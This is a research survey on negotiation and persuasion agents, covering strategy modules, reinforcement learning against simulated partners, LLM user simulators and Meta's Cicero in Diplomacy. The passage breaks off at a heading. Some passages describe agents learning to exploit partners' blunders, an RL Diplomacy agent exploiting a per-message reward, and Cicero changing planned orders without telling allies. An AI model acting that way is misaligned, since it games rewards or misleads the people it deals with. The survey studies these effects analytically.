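A dialogue act records the price a seller asks for but not whether the seller was friendly, firm or apologetic about it. Zhou, Tsvetkov and colleagues (2019), in *Augmenting Non-Collaborative Dialog Systems with Explicit Semantic and Strategic Dialog History*, added 15 tactics from negotiation research, such as building rapport, offering delivery and addressing the buyer's concerns.

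Their seller labels every message so far with its act and tactics, then passes the labels to two finite-state transducers, one for acts and one for tactics. Each transducer changes state with each new label and gives the probability of every label that could come next. A neural network uses these probabilities to predict the tactics of the next message, and then writes the message. The training is still imitation, since it rewards the network for matching the tactics and words that people used.

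In one test, a buyer offered $30 for a tyre kit listed at $40. A version of the system without dialogue acts or tactics answered "I can do that", although the buyer's private target was $36. The full system refused and asked for $38.40. Its act transducer had assigned a probability of 0.51 to proposing a price and only 0.11 to agreeing.

Zhou and colleagues had 50 people bargain with the systems as buyers. The full system sold at an average normalized price of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for the version without acts or tactics. A third version, which tracked the tactics with a recurrent neural network similar to He and colleagues' manager, averaged 0.49.

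In *DialoGraph*, Joshi, Balachandran and colleagues (2021) replaced the transducers with a graph that links each tactic to all the later ones, so the network can learn which earlier tactics matter. They scored sales on a scale where 0 is the buyer's target and 1 is the list price. Against people, their system averaged 0.49 and the transducer system averaged 0.25. The version without a strategy component averaged −2.13, and the one with a recurrent network averaged −3.68.

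The negative averages exaggerate the differences. If an item's list price is $100, a sale at $50 scores 0 when the buyer's target is $50 but −4 when the target is $90. With about 20 dialogues per system, a few scores like −4 could dominate the average. But Joshi and colleagues observed that the weaker systems were more likely to accept unfair offers, so the direction of the result is believable.

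In both studies, the recurrent strategy component led to lower prices than no strategy component. An explicit strategy model can evidently make a negotiator worse if it tracks the conversation poorly.

### Learning from the recorded outcomes

The tactic models still learn what people did, whether or not it worked. Verma and colleagues used offline RL to learn from the outcomes of the Craigslist dialogues as well. Their system, CHAI, uses a language model to suggest replies and chooses among them by estimated value. They tested it as a seller against five simulated buyers built from the agents of He and colleagues. They measured revenue as a share of the list price, counting a rejected offer as 0.

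| Seller | Deal rate | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation with the language model GPT-2 | 32.9% | 0.21 |
| RL over dialogue acts, rewarded for utility | 42.4% | 0.42 |
| RL over dialogue acts, rewarded for length | 80.4% | 0.66 |
| Best version of CHAI | 88.7% | 0.67 |

CHAI earned over three times as much as the imitation model, mostly by closing more deals. Revenue per completed sale was about 76% of the list price for CHAI and 64% for the imitation model. The reward helps explain the high deal rate. CHAI gained 10 points for a sale at the list price and lost 20 for a rejection. In He and colleagues' RL training, a failed negotiation scored no worse than a deal at the other side's target, so holding out was much less risky.

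The imitation model was also a weak baseline. Verma and colleagues had replaced the prices in its training dialogues with a placeholder, so it had little chance to learn how people set prices. When a buyer offered $3,000 a month for a flat listed at $3,395, it countered with $2,200. CHAI used the same language model but had a separate component to judge prices. The comparison shows that this component is valuable, but not that offline RL would beat a good imitation model, such as imitation over acts, which was not one of the sellers tested.

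CHAI's results against people are limited to ratings. Sixteen participants rated it 3.5 out of 5 for human-likeness and the imitation model 2.5, but the study did not compare the prices they paid.

### Strategy modules for large language models

Large language models can write a suitable message for almost any dialogue act, so recent work on explicit strategy has concentrated on choosing the act. The simplest method is to prompt the model to choose. A prompt in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation* (2026) tells the model to list five negotiation strategies each turn, choose one and justify the choice, then write its message.

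Kajare, Priya and colleagues (2026), in *PRISMA*, train a model to name the partner's emotion and its cause, choose one of 12 strategies (such as positive framing or active listening), explain the choice and then reply. ChatGPT wrote most of the training dialogues, following a few examples written by people. The model therefore starts by imitating ChatGPT's choice of strategy, and training on preferred responses then adjusts the model.

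In *METRO*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract strategy from human transcripts. The model labels each message with an act, and a clustering method groups similar points in different conversations. For each group, METRO builds a tree of the sequences of acts that followed and scores each sequence by how its dialogues ended. It lowers the scores of sequences with few examples to avoid copying a move that succeeded once by luck. During a negotiation, METRO finds the tree for the most similar situation and adds its best sequences to the language model's prompt, so the model needs no further training.

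Yang and colleagues compared it with other strategy modules on the Craigslist task, with the system as the buyer. A negotiation counted as a success if it ended in a deal within eight turns.

| Buyer | Success with simulated sellers | Success with people |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 18.5% | 28.3% |
| PPDPP, a small trained planner | 25.0% | 38.3% |
| GDP-Zero, which searches simulated continuations | 49.5% | 45.0% |
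| PRINCIPLES, which extracts written rules from past dialogues | 48.5% | 46.7% |
| METRO | 57.5% | 48.3% |

All four modules did better than the plain prompt, both with simulated sellers and with people. The differences between the best three almost disappeared with people, where METRO led PRINCIPLES by one deal in 60.

Some systems still separate strategy from wording as strictly as in 2018. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), a test of negotiating agents, a simulator first chooses the action and price for the tested agent's negotiating partner. A language model then puts them into words, with instructions not to change either.

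Just asking a model to state its strategy may achieve much less. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate a car sale with ten terms, including price, delivery and warranty. In some conditions, they told one or both sides the other's priorities. The models' written reasoning showed that they understood this information and considered it early, but they often used it to accommodate the other side. When only the seller knew the buyer's priorities, the buyer did better and the seller did worse than when neither side knew the other's.

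Cosentino and colleagues then required each model to write down, before every offer, what it would give up and what it would ask for in return. Individual offers looked more strategic, but the final agreements were no more efficient. Each plan covered only one exchange, and the models failed to connect these exchanges into a strategy for the whole negotiation. The first price mentioned still influenced the final terms more than the two sides' priorities did.

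## Reinforcement learning against an imitated partner

Reinforcement learning takes thousands of practice negotiations, far more than researchers can run with people, so Lewis et al. and He et al. had their agents practise against a fixed copy of the imitation model. The agents were no longer copying the transcripts, but anything they learned about how people respond to an offer still came from the transcripts, because their partner had been trained on them.

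Chawla and colleagues argue that the standard procedure, training an agent by reinforcement learning (RL) against a partner that imitates human dialogue, is fundamentally flawed. A partner trained on transcripts that mostly end in agreement will usually give in when the agent repeats a greedy demand, and RL then makes the agent more likely to make that demand.

Suppose an agent can ask for a division worth 6 points to it or one worth 8, and its partner, whether human or simulated, accepts the smaller demand 90% of the time. Asking for 6 earns 5.4 points on average, so asking for 8 is better only if the partner accepts more than 67.5% of the time. If people accept the larger demand half the time, it earns 4 points on average. But if the simulated partner accepts it 75% of the time, it earns 6 points in training, and RL will teach the agent to make it. The agent will then earn 1.4 points less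 per negotiation with people than it would by asking for 6.

Two agents trained this way also bargain badly with each other. In an example from Chawla and colleagues, the pool held a book, two hats and two balls. If one agent had taken the hats, the other the balls and either of them the book, they would have scored 8 and 6 points. Both insisted on the book, which was worth only 2 points to each, until the dialogue reached its length limit and both scored 0.

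### Two rewards and three partners

A developer can change what the agent is rewarded for or whom it practises with. Chawla and colleagues tried both. For the reward, they used a formula that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999, because pure self-interest did not explain how people bargain:

U = x − a · max(0, y − x) − b · max(0, x − y)

Here *x* is the agent's score and *y* is its partner's. The weight *a* sets how much the agent loses for being behind, and *b* sets how much it loses for being ahead. When both weights are 0, the reward is the agent's own score, and Chawla and colleagues call this reward selfish. Their fair reward sets both weights to 0.75.

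In the dialogue at the start of this report, Alice took the hat and balls and scored 8 points to Bob's 0. Her selfish reward is 8, and her fair reward is 8 − 0.75 × 8 = 2. If Bob had received the hat and Alice everything else, she would still have scored 8, but Bob would have scored 7, and her fair reward would have been 8 − 0.75 × 1 = 7.25. The selfish reward is 8 for both deals, so it gives Alice no reason to prefer the one that is better for Bob.

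When the agent is ahead, the fair reward simplifies to 0.25x + 0.75y, so an extra point for the partner is worth three times as much as an extra point for the agent. The reward can be negative when the agent is far behind. A deal that gives the agent 2 points and the partner 8 has a reward of 2 − 0.75 × 6 = −2.5, which is worse than the 0 for no deal.

Chawla and colleagues first trained a selfish agent and a fair agent against the imitation model. They then used each as a fixed partner to train a new selfish agent and a new fair agent, for six agents in all. Each agent practiced in about 16,000 dialogues, and any dialogue that reached 20 messages counted as a walkaway, with 0 points for both sides. Between 90 and 103 people then negotiated with each agent.

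| Agent's reward | Training partner | Walkaways | Agent's points | Human's points | Joint points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | Imitated | 19.8% | 5.58 | 4.70 | 10.28 |
| Selfish | Fair | 24.4% | 5.20 | 4.59 | 9.79 |
| Selfish | Selfish | 9.7% | 5.90 | 6.18 | 12.09 |
| Fair | Imitated | 5.2% | 5.99 | 5.72 | 11.71 |
| Fair | Fair | 6.0% | 6.04 | 5.87 | 11.91 |
| Fair | Selfish | 5.2% | 5.80 | 5.59 | 11.39 |

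The first row shows the standard method. Replacing its imitated partner with a selfish one halved the walkaways and raised the joint score by 1.8 points, about 1.5 of which went to the human. The differences between the six agents' own scores were not statistically significant, so a user who cared only about their own result would have no clear reason to choose one agent over another.

Chawla and colleagues describe the selfish agent trained against the selfish partner as superior to the other variants. It was clearly better than the other two selfish agents for the people who negotiated with it, but the evidence does not show that it was better than the fair agents. It led the best of them by an average of 0.18 joint points, and both agents' averages have standard errors above 0.4. People were also more satisfied with the fair agents' deals than with the selfish agents' and liked the fair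 agents more. Changing the reward worked about as well as changing the partner and took one fewer round of training.

The study also lacks the comparison that matters most for the argument against imitation, because the imitation model never negotiated with these people. In 2017, about a third of the RL agent's dialogues with people produced no deal, but we can't compare the walkaways directly with that figure because the researchers treated mismatches differently. In nearly 30% of the new dialogues, the human and the agent recorded different divisions. The researchers corrected these by hand where the intended deal was clear, whereas in 2017 a mismatch scored 0.

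### Why a stubborn partner taught compromise

A selfish partner doesn't give in to repeated demands. If the agent doesn't give way either, the dialogue reaches 20 messages and the agent scores 0. When the agent offered the partner something, the dialogue ended in a deal more often and the agent scored above average. The agent learned to make concessions because they earned it points, although its reward didn't include the partner's score.

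Some of these concessions did not lower the agent's score. In one negotiation, a person valued the single book at 10 points and everything else at 0. The agent valued the book at 2, each of three hats at 1 and the ball at 5. It first asked for the ball and the book. When the person objected, it asked for the ball and two hats, which were also worth 7 points to it, and the person got the full 10.

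A fair partner had the opposite effect. In dialogues between programs, the selfish agents that had practised with the imitated or the fair partner tended to exploit agents trained with the fair reward. The fair agents dealt fairly when they had the upper hand but had not learned to refuse bad deals, even though the fair reward is negative for a deal as bad as 2 to 8. They had practised only with the accommodating imitation model and had probably met few demands for such a deal.

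The selfish agent that practised with this partner had the most walkaways. In one dialogue, it valued the book at 8 points, the hat at 2 and the balls at 0. A person offered it the book and asked for the rest "to make sure we both get 5". Accepting would have given the agent 8 points, but it asked for the book and the hat again, and the person left.

People differ, so training should ideally include both stubborn and generous partners. Chawla and colleagues tried this, but training became unstable. They suggest that the dialogues may be too short for an agent to work out what kind of partner it has.

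### Correcting the partner during training

The selfish partner fixed a fault that the researchers already knew about. *Targeted Data Acquisition for Evolving Negotiation Agents* describes a way to correct a partner's faults as the agent discovers them. The study's agents play the item-division game using dialogue acts, such as propose and insist, instead of English sentences.

After a round of practice, the method gives each negotiation a score:

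s = min log p(xₜ | x₀, …, xₜ₋₁)

where *p* is the probability that the partner's model gives to the agent's move *xₜ*, and the minimum is over all the agent's moves. A very low score means the agent did something the partner had hardly seen in its training data. The 500 negotiations with the lowest scores go to an expert, who takes over the partner's side and plays to the end. The researchers add these dialogues to the partner's data, retrain it and let the agent continue. If the expert refuses a repeated demand, the retrained partner should refuse it too, and repeating it will stop paying.

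This resembles DAgger, except that the expert corrects the partner, and the agent learns only from how the partner's responses change.

The researchers first trained the agent and partner on a deliberately poor set of dialogues with little variety and many agreements. They compared their method with imitation, plain RL, and a mixture that alternates RL and supervised updates. In tests, 101 people each faced every version. The new agent did better relative to its partners than the mixture did, and it reached Pareto-optimal deals more often than plain RL. But all the agents, including the expert, scored below the people they faced.

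The new agent is a compromise between the alternatives, and which method looks best depends on the measure. In simulation, it reached the highest possible joint score in 4% of negotiations, compared with 3% for plain RL, 6% for the mixture and 7% for imitation. People rated the new agent and the mixture as the fairest and most effective, and most wanted one of these two to represent them. Yet the mixture did worse against its partners than plain RL, so people did not equate effectiveness with winning the most points.

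The researchers also tried adding a point to the reward whenever a deal was Pareto-optimal. The agent reached more agreements, but fewer of them were Pareto-optimal. This may be because the bonus gave no credit for deals that were nearly Pareto-optimal, while the Fehr–Schmidt formula distinguishes slightly unequal deals from very unequal ones.

The "expert" was a model trained to imitate the full set of human dialogues, so the experiment shows that an agent can benefit when its training partner has learned from better human data. It doesn't show what live human experts would add. The researchers estimate that 50 people could finish 500 negotiations in about ten minutes, so using human experts would at least be practical.

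### What a simulated partner has to get right

A negotiating agent should avoid people's mistakes, but its simulated partner should reproduce them, because the agent has to learn how people will respond. *Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026) calls the agent a solver and the partner a sampler. The main objection to imitation, that it copies human weaknesses, is therefore a reason to use it for the partner. The imitated partner of 2017 was flawed because it copied people badly, accepting repeated demands that people often refused.

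In training, the partner's most important responses are those that determine which of the agent's options earns more points. In the earlier example, people accept the demand for 8 points half the time. A partner that accepts it 60% of the time is inaccurate but does no harm, because asking for 6 still earns more. If the partner accepts it 75% of the time, demanding 8 earns more in training, so the agent learns the wrong strategy, however natural the partner's English. A partner that accepts less often than people do can even help. The selfish partner was probably more stubborn than most people, but practising with it made the agent better to deal with. A partner that was far too stubborn would presumably teach an agent to give away points for no reason.

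The imitated partner also has to remain accurate as the agent changes, because during RL the agent keeps trying moves that the transcripts may not contain. Green and Plunkett avoided this problem on eBay by restricting their agent to common offers.

The most direct test of a simulated partner is to train an agent with it and see how the agent does with people. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) did this in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, though their assistant helped people write rather than bargain. They trained copies of one assistant against different simulated users, all built from the same language model. One simulated user was only prompted to play the role, while another had learned to imitate users' messages in WildChat, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots.

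Training with the prompted user raised the assistant's score in simulation from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100. But when 283 people compared assistants side by side, they preferred this assistant to the untrained version only 51% of the time, which is no better than chance. They preferred the assistant trained with the imitated user 58% of the time. On a separate benchmark, using a larger language model made the imitated user a better training partner but did not improve the prompted one.

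A second study is less favourable to imitation. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people on customer-service tasks. It scored each simulated customer on how closely its behaviour and its ratings of the service matched people's. The best scored 76.0 out of 100, while one group of people compared with another scored 92.7. The simulated customers were too cooperative and rarely showed realistic frustration, so service agents succeeded more often with them than with people. UserLM-8B, which was trained to imitate WildChat users, scored 62.0, while a general-purpose model of similar size scored 69.5.

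The two results may be compatible. The simulated customers in Zhou and colleagues' study had to follow detailed instructions, which a small model trained on casual chat may do poorly. The study's index also measures resemblance rather than usefulness for training. Neither study measured how often a simulated person refuses an offer, which matters most in bargaining.

### How well language models simulate negotiators

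Studies of bargaining have found the same excessive cooperation. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had groups of three trade coloured chips with private values. In one version, groups of people achieved 59% of the possible gains and groups of language models 62%. People tended to offer about as many chips as they asked for, while the models often offered more than they asked for, sometimes at a loss, and other models usually accepted. The totals alone would have made the models seem a good substitute for people.

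Such partners also reward tactics that would fail with a person. *LLM Agents for Bargaining with Utility-based Feedback* (2025) describes a negotiation in which a small model, as the buyer, proposed an even lower price and still got a deal from the model playing the seller. A person would probably have stopped negotiating. Cosentino and colleagues found that models often use knowledge of the other side's priorities to accommodate it. This suggests that an agent that practises with them has little chance to learn that revealing its own priorities can lead to a worse deal.

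Language models can be more or less agreeable than people. In *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue*, Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2025) compared 248 human disputes over a mail-order shirt with 250 simulated ones for each of four models. People walked away from 13% of their disputes, Gemini 2.0 Flash from 53%, GPT-4.1 from 22% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from none. Claude's mix of tactics, such as proposals, facts and threats, was by far the closest to people's, but an agent that practised with it would learn that no demand is too high, because Claude never walked away.

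Kwon and colleagues had given each model a personality drawn from the range found among the human participants, a common way to make simulated people more varied. In a second study of the same dispute, *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?*, Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) found that the resulting variation didn't match people's. Models told to be more agreeable got lower scores, but no personality trait significantly predicted people's scores. The models also made concessions earlier and kept making them, while people usually began by establishing the facts.

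Andric found that simulated negotiations can unfold differently yet all end the same way. Five agents, all running the same language model, had 15 turns to agree on a regulation, after which an authority would decide any open issues. Without structured notes, 314 of 315 negotiations ended with no agreement. In one scenario, agents running DeepSeek V3.2 in reasoning mode took a different path every time and softened their positions in 93% of runs, but no run ended in agreement. When the models kept short notes on concessions and open issues, most runs ended in agreement, including all 15 in some scenarios. Such uniform results are unlike human negotiations, which rarely fail or succeed every time, though Andric had no human groups on the same task for comparison. He recommends checking how a simulator's negotiations end before using it.

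One likely cause is the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) report in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* that this training makes models worse at matching human behaviour. Training for reasoning may add to the problem. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) compared models with human players of Diplomacy, a board game about alliances, and found that a small model trained on mathematical and coding reasoning differed markedly from the humans.

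A developer who can't afford many tests with people can at least test an agent against partners it hasn't practised with. Suh and colleagues did this and found that assistants trained with prompted users did well with their own training partner but worse with the imitated one. Bergemann and colleagues propose training against a population of models, or against earlier versions of the agent, so that it can't rely on one opponent's habits. Liu and colleagues tested their trained buyer against an unfamiliar and more capable seller, and it still did much better than the untrained version. But that seller was also a language model, so the buyer may have learned to exploit a weakness that language models share and people don't.

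## Diplomacy: planning combined with a model of human play

Cicero, a program that Meta entered in an online league for the board game Diplomacy in 2022, used imitation to predict what people would do and to write its messages, but it chose its own moves by planning (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022, *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*). Its negotiations were much harder than the sale of a television because it had to deal with six people at once over many turns, and any of them could lie to it.

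Diplomacy's seven players each control a European power on a map with 34 supply centres, and a player who captures 18 of them wins. Each turn begins with private conversations between pairs of players. Everyone then submits orders for their armies and fleets at the same time, and they are free to break their promises. Sides of equal strength usually reach a standoff, so a player normally needs support from someone else's unit to make progress. Because support works only if it matches the move exactly, much of the talk is about who will support whom and where.

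When a game in Cicero's league ended without a winner, each player received a share of the score proportional to the square of their number of supply centres. A player with 10 centres, facing six players with 4 each, would get 100/(100 + 96), or 51%. Seven equally good players would each average one seventh of the score, or 14.3%.

### Why imitation was not enough

*Supplementary Materials for Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) describes how a single message could mislead an imitation model. The model was predicting England's orders from the board and the conversation. It gave about a 94% probability that England would ship an army to Norway, a natural continuation of its opening. Russia, which wanted the army elsewhere, then thanked England for agreeing to ship it to Belgium. England had not agreed to this, but the model now gave Belgium a probability of 85%. In human games,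 people mostly write such a message after a real agreement, so the model had learned to associate the thanks with the move without learning that the agreement causes both.

Imitation models also struggle to match people who plan far ahead. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) discusses a chess model trained to imitate players rated 1900 to 1999. It plays clearly below their level except in the fastest games, where people have little time to think. When Jacob and colleagues added a search through 50 simulated continuations per move, the model's accuracy at predicting these players' moves rose from 53.2% to 54.3%. Some versions with search won over 90% of games against the plain model and still predicted people better. Imitation therefore falls short of strong players partly because it fails to copy their planning.

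### Why self-play was not enough

*No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2021) trained an agent called DORA entirely by self-play in the version of the game without messages. In a two-player variant, DORA averaged 87% of the score over 26 games against top human players. In the seven-player game, one DORA among six copies of SearchBot, an agent built on human data, scored 11.0%, below an equal share of 14.3%. But one SearchBot among six DORAs scored 1.1%.

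The likely reason is that DORA had learned conventions that only its own copies shared. Suppose two allies want to capture a province. Either can attack while the other supports, but this works only if both choose the same arrangement. Self-play can settle on either one, and nothing in the reward favours the one people use. Even two separately trained versions of DORA played poorly together. The first scored 7.5% among six copies of the second, and the second scored 3.2% among six copies of the first.

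*Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) confirmed the problem in a tournament with 62 people. Each game had one agent and six people, again without messages, and each agent played 50 games.

| Agent | Training | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | Self-play alone | 13% |
| BRBot | Best response to an imitation model | 23% |
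| Diplodocus-Low | Self-play with a weaker pull towards human play | 26% |
| Diplodocus-High | Self-play with a stronger pull towards human play | 27% |

BRBot learned much as the item-division agents did, by practising against a model that imitates human players. It did fairly well against people, and its scores don't clearly differ from those of the two Diplodocus agents, given standard errors of 3 to 4 points. But among a mixed group of programs, BRBot scored 18%, while the Diplodocus agents scored 28% and 29%. The researchers suggest that BRBot had learned to rely on blunders that the imitation model makes more often than people do.

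Starting from imitation did not solve the problem either. An agent that began with a model trained to imitate humans and then trained by ordinary self-play scored 15% in the same group, and its moves became less human as training went on. To remain compatible with people, an agent needs something that keeps its play close to theirs.

### What the planner maximizes

Jacob and colleagues' method, piKL, supplies that pull through a penalty. It assumes that each player chooses a policy π to maximize

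U(π) = u(π) − λ · KL(π ‖ τ)

where *u* is the player's expected score, τ is the imitation policy and KL is the divergence that appeared earlier in the imitation loss. The weight λ sets how much a player gives up by departing from human play. A move that people almost never make is expensive to choose often. If the other players' policies stay fixed, the best policy gives each move *a* a probability proportional to

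τ(a) · exp(u(a)/λ)

Suppose that, after Russia's false thank-you, the imitation policy gives the English army an 85% chance of moving to Belgium and a 15% chance of moving to Norway, and that the expected score is 0.17 for Belgium and 0.20 for Norway. The table shows the resulting policy for four weights.

| λ | Norway | Belgium |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 16% | 84% |
| 0.03 | 32% | 68% |
| 0.01 | 78% | 22% |
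| 0.003 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% |

As the weight λ shrinks, England goes from nearly copying the imitation model to choosing the better move almost every time. At λ = 0.01, the 78% mixture has a value of 0.1835 after the penalty, compared with 0.1810 for always choosing Norway and 0.1745 for copying the imitation policy exactly. In the real game, each player's best policy depends on the others' policies, so piKL updates them all repeatedly until they converge.

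Cicero uses different weights for other players and for itself. To predict the others, it draws the weight λ from six values between 0.001 and 0.3, since some people stick closely to what they have said and others follow their interests. For its own orders, it uses 0.003 and picks the move with the highest u(a) + λ log τ(a). Norway scores 0.194 and Belgium 0.170, so Cicero would choose Norway despite the thank-you. It would choose Belgium only if Norway's advantage were less than about half a percentage point of the final score. The actual weights also vary with how uncertain the position is.

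The expected scores come from a value model that Cicero's developers trained with reinforcement learning. They used self-play without messages because simulating conversations in millions of practice turns would have taken too much computation. They kept the play close to human games by applying the same kind of penalty.

### From a planned move to a message

For each decision, Cicero first uses an imitation model to predict everyone's orders from the board and the conversations. The planner adjusts these predictions according to what would benefit each player, then chooses Cicero's orders. In one example, Cicero was playing France and proposed ending a fight with England, and its orders depended on England's reply. When England agreed, Cicero predicted an 85% chance that England would withdraw, and pulled back its fleet. When England replied that it could not trust France, Cicero predicted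 an attack and kept its defences. When England agreed but also asked France to leave two valuable territories, Cicero withdrew the fleet but kept its armies in place.

The planner next gives the language model an intent, made up of Cicero's planned orders and a set of orders for the person it is addressing. The planner chooses that person's orders from those they are reasonably likely to play, picking the ones best for Cicero. This resembles choosing a dialogue act before wording a Craigslist offer, except that an intent specifies moves on the board and leaves the choice between asking, promising and explaining to the language model.

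The language model has 2.7 billion parameters and learned from 12.9 million messages in 40,408 human games. None of those messages was labeled with an intent, so the developers trained another model to infer which orders each one implied. They removed the 5% of turns in which players seemed most likely to have lied about their orders, because dishonest messages would have taught that model to connect words with the wrong moves.

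Experts judged messages for 126 game situations. They found that 93% of the messages from a model given intents agreed with the agent's plan, compared with 83% from a model given only the game and the conversation. They rated 37% of the messages with intents as notably high quality, compared with 29% of those without.

Several filters then check each message. Sixteen classifiers look for contradictions and nonsense, and rejected 53% of the candidates in the league games. Another filter rejects messages that make the planned orders seem less likely. A third estimates how the recipient would respond and discards messages that would hurt Cicero's position, such as one telling an opponent where Cicero is about to attack. Cicero repeats the planning as the conversation continues and submits its latest orders when the turn ends.

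### Forty games in an online league

Cicero played 40 league games between August and October 2022 against 82 people, who did not know that an AI was in their games. Each negotiation period lasted five minutes. Cicero sent 5,277 messages and averaged 25.8% of the score. It ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game and second among the 19 who played at least five. The player ahead of it averaged 35.1% over 11 games. Cicero also won an eight-game tournament within the league.

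Cicero scored about 1.8 times the 14.3% that a player only as good as its opponents would have earned. Bakhtin and colleagues note that it scored more than twice its opponents' average of 12.4%. That ratio is larger because the scores in each game add up to 100%, so every point Cicero gained lowered its opponents' average. The result is strong, although many of the 82 opponents played only one or two games and the short turns suited a program that could hold six conversations at once.

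### Separating planning from dialogue

To find out which parts mattered, the developers ran simulated games with one test agent among six copies of another. The imitation agent chose both its orders and the intents for its messages by copying people.

| Test agent | Among six imitation agents | Among six Ciceros |
|---|---|---|
| Cicero | 32.0% | 14.3% |
| Cicero, neither sending nor reading messages | 10.8% | 10.5% |
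| Cicero, with a value model trained only on human games | 25.8% | 8.2% |
| Cicero, without intents or filters | 35.5% | 14.5% |
| Cicero, sending about four times as many messages | 50.4% | 15.7% |
| Imitation agent | 14.3% | 4.5% |

Planning helped against both Ciceros and imitation agents. When the other players were Ciceros, the imitation agent, which does not plan, scored 9.8 points less than Cicero, while a Cicero that ignored all conversation scored only 3.8 points less. When the other players were imitation agents, removing dialogue lowered the score more than removing planning did.

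The imitation agents were easy to win over, so simulations with them exaggerated the value of talk. In human games, friends exchange many friendly messages, so these agents treated a large number of messages as a sign of friendship, almost regardless of content. Removing Cicero's intents and filters improved its score in these simulations because more messages reached the agents. A developer who trusted the results would have removed two parts that the experts' ratings had shown to be useful.

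Cicero's developers used records from the league to compare the orders it chose before each conversation with those it chose afterwards. Conversation raised the number of support moves it successfully coordinated with other players from 2.1 to 2.6 per game, compared with 3.5 for the people in those games.

### Did Cicero persuade people?

In *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024) asked whether Cicero won by negotiating or by moving its units well. They ran 24 new games in which two to four people played against copies of Cicero, and a copy won 20. Before each negotiation, the people entered the orders they planned to give. Cicero's plans were already on record, so the researchers could see whose plans changed. They counted a suggestion as persuasive if the recipient carried it out and had not already planned to.

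People and Cicero each made suggestions in about 8% of their messages. People persuaded other people in 21.1% of attempts, while Cicero persuaded people in 10.9%. People persuaded Cicero in only 8.6% of attempts.

Part of this gap may exist because the players distrusted suggestions from programs. They knew that some of their opponents were programs and became good at identifying them, so even excellent messages from Cicero may have had less effect. The comparison therefore doesn't isolate Cicero's skill with words, and the result might have been different in the original league, where people didn't know that a program was playing.

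Wongkamjan and colleagues also had copies of Cicero play each other with different kinds of messages. Messages limited to game moves helped most, but they gained only 0.2 more supply centres than random messages from old games, and that difference could have been chance. Playing as France instead of Russia added 2.8 centres. However, the earlier simulations had already found that talking more to a Cicero made little difference, so these games are weak evidence about the value of talking to people.

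The evidence still suggests that Cicero succeeded mainly through tactics. Its planner considered messages only in terms of the current turn's moves. It did not plan how to build trust over several turns, when to ask a question or how to justify a request, all of which a skilled human negotiator would think about.

### Did it keep its promises?

Cicero was mostly honest when it wrote a message, because its design based messages on the orders it intended to give. Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who helped develop it, gives a strategic reason for this design in *AI Finds A Way* (2026). But the planner could change those orders after a later message, and nothing required Cicero to tell an ally about the change. Cicero could also avoid mentioning an attack.

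Wongkamjan and colleagues counted a commitment as broken whenever a player agreed to a move and then did something else, even if the player didn't intend to deceive. They found broken commitments in 0.8% of Cicero's messages to people and 1.5% of people's messages to each other. Only about half of the cases their software flagged were real, so the exact rates are unreliable.

People nevertheless marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of the messages they received from other people. By their own account, they also lied to Cicero more often, in 5.3% of their messages to it (273 of about 5,150) compared with 2.0% of their messages to each other (45 of about 2,280). Keeping more promises than people do is apparently not enough for a negotiator to earn their trust.

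### General language models at the same table

*Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) introduced software that lets general-purpose language models play the full game without special training. Citing the 2024 findings, it suggests that training for communication may matter less than researchers had thought. That conclusion seems premature, because Cicero's tactical advantage could have hidden the effect of its weaker persuasion. What players say might matter much more when their tactical skill is equal.

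*DipLLM* (2025) describes a language model fine-tuned to choose moves in the version of Diplomacy without messages. The model outperformed Cicero in that version with 1.5% of the data Cicero needed. The result suggests that general language models can greatly reduce the game data required, but the experiment did not test negotiation.

*Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Yan, Yu et al., 2026) studied a 235-billion-parameter model trained by reinforcement learning to play the full game, including messages. Unlike Cicero's training, this model's training had no penalty for drifting from the starting model. The agent gained 1 point for each supply centre it captured, lost 1 point for each it lost, and gained 0.02 points for each message it sent during movement phases, so 50 messages earned the same reward as one capture, regardless of their content.

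Yan and colleagues analysed two training runs, only one of which improved the agent's play. The transcripts contained degenerate text, switches between languages and a Napoleonic persona with royal titles. They also found that the agent had extended rewarded behaviour to similar actions that earned no reward. When they added selected findings from the transcripts to an untrained agent's instructions, its game score rose by 14.2%.

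## Asking for charity donations

Cicero won games through good tactics even though its messages persuaded few people. Someone asking for a charity donation can use only words, so this task more directly tests whether a model can learn to persuade by imitation. In *Persuasion for Good*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2019) paired Mechanical Turk workers and asked one in each pair to persuade the other to donate part of their pay to Save the Children. Their dataset, PersuasionForGood, contains 1,017 conversations.

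The persuader saw tips on persuasion with example sentences, while the listener knew only that the conversation would be about a charity. After at least ten turns, each privately entered an amount to donate, up to the full payment for the task. Fifty-four percent of the listeners donated, and the average donation was $0.35. Some of them would probably have donated if asked on a form, but the study had no such comparison group, so we can't tell how many donations the persuaders caused.

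The private entry matters because the transcripts make persuasion look more successful than it was. In the conversations studied in detail, 236 listeners agreed to donate while talking. Of these, 88 gave nothing and 22 gave less than they promised. A program that counts "I'd love to donate" as a success would be wrong about many of these listeners.

### Which strategies went with donations

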